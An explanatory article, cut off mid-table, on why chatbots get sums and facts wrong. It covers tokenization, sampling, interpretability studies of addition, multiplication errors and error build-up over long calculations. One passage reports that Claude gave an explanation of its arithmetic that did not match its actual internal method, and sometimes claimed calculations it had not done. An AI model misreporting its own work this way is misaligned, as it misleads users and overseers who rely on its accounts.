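# Why chatbots get calculations and facts wrong, and why users are warned to check them

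## How a chatbot produces a number or a fact

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are mathematical functions that take in text and produce more text. The same model can explain a tax form, add up a bill and give the year a bridge opened. It produces all of these answers by the same process and in much the same confident tone, and some of them are wrong. The companies therefore include general notices in the interface, help pages or terms of use that output may be wrong.

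Suppose someone asks a chatbot in December 2026, "How many years ago did the Eiffel Tower open?" The tower opened in 1889, so the right answer is 137. The chatbot has to recall the opening year, identify the current year and subtract one from the other, and it can get any one of these steps wrong while getting the others right.

### From the question to the first word of the answer

The software first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one to three digits. A common rule of thumb is that a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, but the split varies between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), a comparison of the schemes that different models use, found that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini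 and Grok split it into five.

Chatbots split numbers into tokens too, and developers have chosen different ways to do it. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models and early Llama models among those that give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition, GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left and puts any left over in a shorter last token, so it receives 1889 as "188" followed by "9". Gemini 2.5 receives four separate digits, according to the same study. Token counts from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two Claude models also group digits in threes.

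The token "188" has an arbitrary code number in the model's vocabulary, just as "tower" does. That code number does not represent a quantity, so anything in the model that reflects the size of 188 comes from training.

Given the tokens of the question, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of thirty tokens takes thirty runs. If the answer to the Eiffel Tower question so far is "The Eiffel Tower opened in", a good model will give "188" a very high probability, and in the next run it will do the same for "9".

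### Where the probabilities come from

Those probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are largely random at first. The training program keeps slightly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Over millions of sentences, "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations, while most other words become unlikely.

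According to OpenAI, the finished model does not keep copies of the text it learned from. It has no table of landmarks and opening dates to consult. It produces the year 1889 because training adjusted its parameters so that those digits are likely to follow words about the Eiffel Tower's opening. This usually works for the Eiffel Tower because a great many texts give its date. But OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* acknowledges that the most likely next words are sometimes not the most accurate ones, and for that reason it tells people not to rely on the output for facts.

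A pretrained model needs further training to become a chatbot. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University, presents next-word prediction as the starting point of a more complex story. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers. They also have people or programs score the model's own answers, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics, a program can score an answer by comparing it with a known solution.

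This later training shapes how a model answers as well as what it says. It gives the model the habit of answering directly, along with any habit it has of hedging (adding words that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "might") or abstention (declining to answer). The model produces a hedge by predicting tokens, as it does the rest of the reply. Whether hedges appear in the right places depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated or internal confidence matches how often it is right. A fluent, confident sentence does not show that a model is well calibrated.

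### Written working and tool calls

A model can reply to the Eiffel Tower question with the single token "137". Many current models first write out intermediate steps, called written working or chain of thought, before giving an answer. Here the working might state that the tower opened in 1889, that the present year is 2026, and that the task is to subtract the first from the second. Each step is added to the text the model uses to make its next prediction, so when the model reaches the answer, both years are already in the text and it only has to subtract.

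The amount of working a chatbot writes out before answering varies greatly with its settings. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that, on a set of addition problems, GPT-5 generated an average of 3,779 tokens per problem with reasoning at its maximum and 21 with reasoning at its minimum. Users often see little of this text, or only a summary of it.

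The other aid is the tool call, a model's request to an outside program such as a calculator, a code runner or a search engine. The model writes the request, such as an instruction to evaluate 2026 − 1889, in a fixed format. The surrounding software recognizes the format, runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A search engine can supply the opening date in the same way.

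Running a program can make the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. A February 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity describes an easy mathematics problem on which ChatGPT took the right approach but missed some of the solutions. A paid version wrote a short program to try every possibility and found all seven.

A model with a tool such as a code runner still has to call it, send the right figures and copy the result correctly. Bie and colleagues asked several 2025 models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code runner did far better than the models without one, and its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying its output.

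### The pocket calculator, and asking the same question twice

A pocket calculator subtracts by a fixed procedure built into its circuits, without using a vocabulary or probabilities. When someone enters 2026 − 1889, the circuits work through the digits, borrowing where needed, and the display shows 137. This procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. However, the calculator cannot supply the year the tower opened, and if someone enters 1899 by mistake, it will subtract 1899.

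A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, mainly because its software is designed to pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. This is called sampling. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 98%, sampling will pick a different one about once in fifty tries. Usually this only changes the wording, since "right", "around" and "back" are all acceptable ways to finish OpenAI's sentence about turning left. In the middle of a number or a date, however, a different token is usually an error.

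Developers can switch off the random draw by setting a control called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. In practice, answers to the same prompt still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers hold the numbers inside a model to limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

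A server handles many people's requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the token probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the written working, and sometimes the answer.

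A chatbot's answer can also change for more ordinary reasons. The earlier conversation may differ, the company may have changed the model, or the chatbot may use a tool one time and not the next. Even strong models can be inconsistent. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a 2026 newsletter post, describes a simple question that Anthropic's Fable model got wrong. OpenAI's Sol, then the strongest released GPT model, got it right on some trials and wrong on others. One person's test of one question can't establish an error rate, but it does show that a single correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

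### Three kinds of error

The Eiffel Tower question can go wrong in three quite different ways.

The first is a slip in calculation. The model has the right years and the right operation, and writes 2026 − 1889 = 127.

Chatbots also state false facts, which is a separate failure from getting arithmetic wrong. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. For example, a chatbot might write, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." The sentence doesn't look odd, because it has the same form as the true one and differs only by a single digit in the year, which should be 1889.

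Finally, a model can calculate correctly from a wrong input or a wrong rule. A model's training text stops at some date, and unless the software supplies today's date, the model may use an earlier year as the current one. If asked how many years have passed since 1889, it may then write 2025 − 1889 = 136, which is correct subtraction but the wrong answer if 2025 has passed. A model can also apply the wrong rule to a discount. If a shop takes 20% off a $200 coat and then a further 10% off the reduced price, the coat costs $144. A chatbot that adds the two discounts together will take 30% off the original price and answer $140.

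These kinds of error can overlap, because a chatbot may use a hallucinated date in a calculation. For example, 2026 − 1899 is 127, so if the answer "127 years" is wrong, a reader who sees only that answer cannot tell whether the model subtracted badly or had the wrong date. The difference matters because a calculator fixes bad subtraction but not a wrong date, which a search may fix. Neither tool will correct a calculation that adds two discounts that should have been applied one after the other.

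### Why a system that proves theorems can still get a household sum wrong

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, set in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by showing that a smooth force can drive a fluid initially at rest to unbounded speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model working with tools and exchanging messages, reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, generating about 130 billion tokens.

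Chatbots can get a subtraction wrong despite their other abilities. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) observe in *Close enough?* that the chatbots people use have improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, but can still make mistakes.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI used an unreleased model, more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, and let it run for days with access to code, while someone asking about a bill gets one public model for a few seconds. But these advantages alone would not make 130 billion tokens trustworthy. Even if only one token in a million were wrong, there would be 130,000 wrong tokens.

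The more important difference is that GPT-6 Astra spent a further 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verifying it there. According to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*, such systems require every step of a calculation to be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) stress that this check is the same whether a person or an AI system found the proof. Because the kernel follows fixed rules, it is in this respect more like a pocket calculator than a chatbot. An invented lemma or an incorrect sum makes the check fail, however convincing the surrounding prose is. The agents could make mistakes along the way as long as none remained in the final proof.

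An ordinary chat answer usually reaches the screen without such a check. The model may reread its own working first, which can catch mistakes, but the rereading is also predicted text and can be wrong too. Attaching Lean to every chat would not be enough, because Lean can confirm that 2026 − 1889 = 137 but cannot work out from mathematical axioms when the Eiffel Tower opened.

Even for the Navier–Stokes proof, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a person must still make sure that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. The Lean reference manual describes a tool that confirms that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement people wrote down beforehand, but people still have to write that statement correctly. A valid proof of the wrong statement would be the same sort of mistake as the $140 coat, where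 every step is valid but the rule does not fit the question.

In a chat, the person who asked has to do all of this checking. Accepting a wrong answer that a check would have caught is called overreliance. Checking the coat's price takes two steps: 20% off $200 leaves $160, and 10% off $160 leaves $144.

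## How a language model does arithmetic without a calculator

When a chatbot answers a sum without calling a tool or writing out its working, the model has to do all the arithmetic in the few runs that produce the answer's tokens. It learned whatever method it uses during training. Its developers did not program one in, so researchers have had to look for the method inside the model. They know a fair amount about how models add two small numbers, but much less about how models multiply.

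### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". The individual units inside such a model are hard to interpret because one unit typically plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Many of these features become active only in recognizable circumstances, such as when a number ends in 9. The researchers then mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer.

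Two groups of features worked in parallel on this sum. One group handled approximate size, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 feeding a feature for sums near 92. The other handled only last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeding a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither group could have determined the answer alone. "Near 92" leaves a range of candidates, and "ends in 5" leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on, but only 95 fits both. The rough estimate was three too low, but the answer was still correct because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to anything from 91 to 99. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

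The last-digit step resembles the table of one-digit sums that children memorize, but the model also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in a table of astronomical observations and in academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the answer.

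The method's inventors report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The account of 36 + 59 is well tested, but it covers only one kind of sum in one model from 2024.

### The explanation the model gives

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced the "95" in that conversation, they found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

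Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, offers a reason why the model's explanation of a sum doesn't match the method it used. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but it had no such text to imitate when it learned to produce a sum directly, so training arrived at a different method. When asked how it got an answer, the model therefore predicts what an explanation of that sum would look like instead of retrieving a record of the calculation.

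A sensible explanation added after a direct answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Working written before the answer is more useful because the model builds on it, but it can also be unreliable. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no evidence that it had.

### Numbers as positions on dials

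A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how these lists change as the number in the prompt goes up from 0 to 99. They tested GPT-J and two other mid-sized open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. Treated as points in space, the lists follow a pattern that combines a straight line with several circles. Larger numbers lie further along the line, while positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. Moving along the line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

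Nine quantities describe the position of a number *a*: *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circles are easier to picture as dials. On the ten-position dial, 36 is at 6, as are 16 and 76, and 59 is at 9. Turning the hand nine steps on from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The two-position dial, which shows whether a number is odd or even, ends on odd, and the hundred-position dial ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name earlier researchers had given to a similar method in much simpler models.

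GPT-J has 28 layers, or stages of processing, and the work moves through them in order:

1. Each of the two numbers gets a helix at its own token.
2. Mostly in layers 9 to 14, a few components copy both helices to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear.
3. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answer tokens.

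To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and overwrote its internal state with the helix for a number from another sum. For example, if the prompt was 12 + 59, they could insert the helix for 36 and see whether the score for 95, the sum of 36 and 59, went up. At its strongest, the effect was about 86% as large as when they inserted the complete internal state for the other number.

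Dials help because the model's internal values are imprecise. Neighboring positions on a ten-position dial are far apart, so a small error usually leaves the hand closest to the right digit. Adding by distance along a line would require placing every number very exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with a line that fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, and for sums up to 100 it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

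The models' mistakes are consistent with this explanation. Without tools or written working, GPT-J correctly added 80.5% of all pairs of numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Missed carries don't seem to explain the ten-too-low errors, which were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. The errors seem to arise in the last step, when the model turns the helix into scores for possible answers. These scores peak every ten numbers, so 85 and 105 score highly along with 95.

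Two studies from 2024 had already found parts of this. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the older model GPT-2-XL extra training on addition and tracked its prediction from layer to layer. ("Fourier features" are the repeating waves that correspond to the dials.) Partway through, the prediction was often within ten of the right answer but not exact, and later layers narrowed it down. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and another favored numbers with the same last digit as 108. When they trained the same network on sums alone, without pretraining, it learned only the rough-size part and was less accurate, so the dials apparently come from learning to predict ordinary text.

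Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in four open models, including GPT-J. In their running example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because many of them each raise its score slightly. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow an algorithm nor recall memorized sums.

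That conclusion seems to conflict with the Clock algorithm, since both studies examined GPT-J. Much of the disagreement may come from describing the model at different levels. A model that tracks rough size on a line and last digits on a dial would contain neurons that respond to a range of results or to a last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several. The evidence for the algorithm is weaker in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models.

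### Longer numbers, tokens and carries

These results all concern numbers that fit into a single token. GPT-J has a token for every number up to 361, and Llama 3.1-8B has one for every number up to 999. The tokenizer splits longer numbers into several tokens, so the model also has to determine the place value of each.

Grouping digits from the left makes arithmetic harder. For GPT-5, the token "188" stands for 1,880 in 1889 but for 188,000 in 188900. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' digit counts were multiples of three, so that every token held exactly three digits.

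Many of the errors in those tests were misalignments, in which the model adds as if one number had been shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the left gives 1,790,115. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often misaligned by three places, while the Gemini 2.5 models, which receive single digits, most often misaligned by one. This strongly suggests that the token boundaries are involved. However, giving every digit its own token does not solve the problem, since the models that do so made more misalignment errors overall.

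Carrying is the other main source of error. Someone adding on paper starts at the right and knows each carry before writing the next digit. A model normally writes a number from the left, so it has to account for any carry from columns it has not yet written.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an account of how models make addition errors. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and the model has to add a carry of 1 from the columns to the right to get 6. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Dividing the first sum by 10 and the second by 100 gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which they call the carry potential. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1. On their account, the model holds a noisy approximation of the carry potential and rounds it down, a process they call "noisy quantization". A little noise makes no difference at 1.51,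 but it may push a carry potential of 1.02 down to 0.99. The model then rounds down to 0 instead of 1 and writes a digit that is one too low.

Researchers tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, working without tools. Errors were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare in between. A noise level of about 0.05 fitted the results best. At that level, the formula gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a wrong carry when the carry potential is 1.02 and practically none when it is 1.51. The researchers also built a procedure that corrects digits using information from inside the model. Supplying it with the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the weaker part of the model's calculation.

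Much larger models show signs of the same thing. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in the tests by Bie and colleagues were "close carries", where the next column to the right added up to exactly 9 or 10. The carry potential tends to be close to 1 in those columns. Misalignments and close carries together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. There are more chances for such errors in longer numbers, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew.

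### Why multiplication is harder

In a sum of two numbers, each column contains two digits and a carry of at most 1. Multiplication mixes the digits much more thoroughly. Here is 347 × 86 = 29,842, worked column by column:

| Place | Products in this column | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
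| Hundreds | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3 × 8 = 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Ten-thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In 347 × 86 = 29,842, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, but the hundreds digit depends on five of the six single-digit products, either directly or through carries. A rough estimate is usually enough to find the first digit, but this answer is only 158 below 30,000, so rounding 347 up to 350 gives 30,100, which starts with the wrong digit. A model that groups digits in threes has a further difficulty because its first token is "298", so it must work out the hundreds digit before it has written any of the answer.

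Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, show how this obstructs learning. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the networks got less than 1% of the products right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. The networks quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but they never learned the four digits in between.

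The researchers attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that one digit of the answer depends on many digits scattered across the question. In a product of two four-digit numbers, ten products of single digits affect the thousands digit. Training improves a network through small adjustments, and these networks got stuck at a point where no small adjustment made the middle digits more accurate. This happened even though they read and wrote numbers starting from the units, which gave them an advantage over a chatbot.

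A network of the same small size can do the task perfectly when trained differently, so the obstacle was the training, not the network's size. Bai and colleagues trained one on examples that at first included the full working, then removed the working bit by bit until only the question and answer remained. It got 100% right. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and its second layer fetched the results needed for each digit of the answer. Another network reached perfect accuracy without seeing any working, because the researchers also trained it to predict the running total for each column, such as the 84 and 58 in the table above.

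Large models do far better than these tiny ones. Without written reasoning, most of the models tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the frontier models could not do five-digit multiplication. A current model will therefore usually get 347 × 86 right but have difficulty when the numbers are a couple of digits longer.

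*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter and Jerzak, 2026) tested models on the same multiplications presented as numerals, number words, images and audio. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, but their answers became much less accurate as the amount of arithmetic increased. This suggests that misreading the question is not the main problem.

Writing out the steps helps a model multiply because it can calculate the products one at a time, but it still has to add them up. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiplied 62 by 79 step by step. It correctly calculated 9 × 62 as 558 and 70 × 62 as 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. A far smaller model, in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), handled the single-digit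 products and the zeros correctly. It then had to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it got none of the multi-digit multiplications right.

### What the wrong answers look like

To study the errors, Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications in October 2026, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. The models had no tools and no room to write out their working. Each prompt contained only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. The table shows how many answers were right, and how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even).

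| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

These accuracy figures are for models far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of just 1.1%, which would be about 330 for 347 × 86.

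When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, over 3,542 errors. Guessing would produce a match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of odd and even more reliably than of the exact digit, which would fit a representation with a separate two-position dial, but they haven't yet looked inside the model to check. The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so it may be peculiar to one model family.

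They also tested whether noisy quantization explains multiplication errors and found that it does not. Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications did not cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and the best-fitting version of the formula predicted the error rates worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that multiplication produces larger carries. Adding three numbers never produces a carry above 2, whereas 99 × 99 produces a carry of 17. The model also has to work out the products before it can carry anything. Carrying still matters, since accuracy was generally lower on problems with more carries, and most wrong digits in the two highest columns were off by one. But nobody has yet found an explanation for multiplication errors as neat as the one for addition.

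People tend to check a chatbot's figure by asking whether it is about the right size, and perhaps whether the last digit is right. Models often get both right even when the answer is wrong. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, reports a model answering 26,911 for 299 × 89 and 24,072 for 378 × 64. The correct products are 26,611 and 24,192, so both wrong answers have the correct last digit and are within about 1% of the correct value. A quick estimate can even make a wrong answer look more plausible than the correct one. Rounding the first problem to 300 × 90 gives 27,000, which is closer to 26,911 than to 26,611.

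Some errors are easier to see. A sum with misaligned digits can be several times too large, and Bie and colleagues found that some models occasionally kept generating digits into the thousands.

An old bookkeepers' check called casting out nines catches many of the errors that an estimate misses. The user adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left, so 299 becomes 20 and then 2, and 89 becomes 17 and then 8. The product of the two results, 2 × 8 = 16, reduces in the same way to 7. The correct answer, 26,611, also reduces to 7, but 26,911 reduces to 1 and so must be wrong. The check also exposes 24,072, which reduces to 6. It misses some errors that a calculator would catch, such as two digits in the wrong order, or Qwen3-8B's 4,858, which also reduces to 7.

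## How errors build up in long calculations

Adding up a forty-item receipt takes thirty-nine additions, and one wrong addition makes the total wrong. A model that writes out a running total can do the additions one at a time instead of all at once.

Models can do much longer calculations when they write out their working. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then named a series of words and asked for the sum of their numbers. The instructions told the models exactly what to look up and add, so they didn't need to plan. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. By the same standard, Claude 4 Sonnet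 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. These are all 2025 models, working without tools.

### Small risks over many steps

The simplest explanation for why every model fails eventually is that each step carries a small, fixed risk of error. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance of a fully correct result falls to half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on short questions can make much longer tasks possible.

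*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 simple steps and found that they rarely recovered after giving a wrong first answer. Average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. The average includes two models that did badly even on short procedures.

The risk of a mistake may also rise as a calculation goes on. In another version of their test, Sinha and colleagues named one word per turn and asked for the new total each time, without written working. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made at least one mistake. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the conversation contained, the more new mistakes a model made at turn 100. A likely reason is that pretraining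 teaches a model to continue a text in the same way, and a text full of errors tends to continue with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models trained to write out their working did not, even when every earlier total was wrong.

The same decline appears in tax-law calculations, where *Law And Order* (2026) found that errors were most common in the longer chains. A tax return can be long because it has larger numbers or more operations. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) separates these two effects. Larger numbers mainly make the arithmetic harder, whereas extra operations also require the model to work out how more quantities relate.

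### A threshold for errors

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different account of how the risk of error grows with length. It is based on attention, which a transformer uses to weight earlier tokens when it produces the next one. To add one column of a long sum, a model needs only two digits and a carry. In their account, the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens at each step, which shifts its internal result slightly away from the correct one, and these shifts add up as the number of tokens grows.

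A small shift in the model's internal values doesn't change its output, because the model must choose from a limited set of tokens and the correct one is still the closest match. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% on short tasks. Once the shift crosses a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

To turn this into a formula, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest shift during a calculation is a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution in each of several directions, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task. The accuracy is then

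accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the area under the curve *t*<sup>*s*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*</sup> between 0 and *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the whole area under the same curve. The length *c* is the number of digits, list items or moves. The number of error directions, *q*, reflects how many wrong tokens are plausible alternatives to the right one. The noise rate, *r*, is the average squared shift at length 1 divided by the square of the threshold, not the chance of an error per step.

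When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table shows the results for *r* = 0.001 alongside those for a fixed risk of 1.32% per step, which gives the same accuracy at length 30. These values are illustrative and do not come from any model.

| Length | Threshold formula (*q* = 2, *r* = 0.001) | Fixed risk of 1.32% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 88% |
| 20 | 92% | 77% |
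| 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |

If the risk of error is the same at every step, accuracy starts falling at the first step. Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays flat at first and then drops steeply, so a model could look flawless in tests of length 10 and still fail a third of the time at length 30.

Raju and Netrapalli report that the simpler formula, (1 − *r*)<sup>length</sup>, fits their data badly. It assumes that errors at each step are independent. But a transformer uses the same slightly faulty attention weights throughout, so an early token that it encodes wrongly can keep distorting later steps.

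For very long calculations, the accuracy given by the threshold formula falls more slowly than exponentially. When *c* is large, *x* = *q*/(2*rc*²) is close to zero, where *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> is almost 1, so the area γ(*s*, *x*) is approximately *x*<sup>*s*</sup>/*s*. With *s* = *q*/2, the accuracy is proportional to (1/*c*²)<sup>*q*/2</sup>, which is *c*<sup>−*q*</sup>. Doubling the length of a long task therefore divides the accuracy by about 2<sup>*q*</sup>. In the worked case, this is a factor of about four, from 9.5% at length 100 to 2.5% at length 200. The exponent printed in the paper's main text is twice as large, which would mean a factor of sixteen, but the formula and the derivation in the paper's appendix both give *c*<sup>−*q*</sup>.

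One result seems to conflict with the threshold formula. Bie and colleagues took additions with exactly 15 close carries, the borderline columns where models tend to make mistakes, and looked at which one went wrong first. The pattern was close to what independent coin flips would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the numbers were all around 75 digits long, so the comparison can't show whether the risk at each carry rises with length. It also leaves out misaligned digits.

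### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks: reversing a list, a chain of multiply-and-add steps, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. They sent 203,019 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually 200 for each length. The models could write out their working but could not use tools in these tests.

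The formula matched the measured accuracy well in almost every case. As a rough guide, accuracy has dropped to about 60% by a length of 1/√*r* (32 in the worked case), where *r* is the fitted noise rate. The table gives that length for five of the tasks, calculated from the published values of *r*.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
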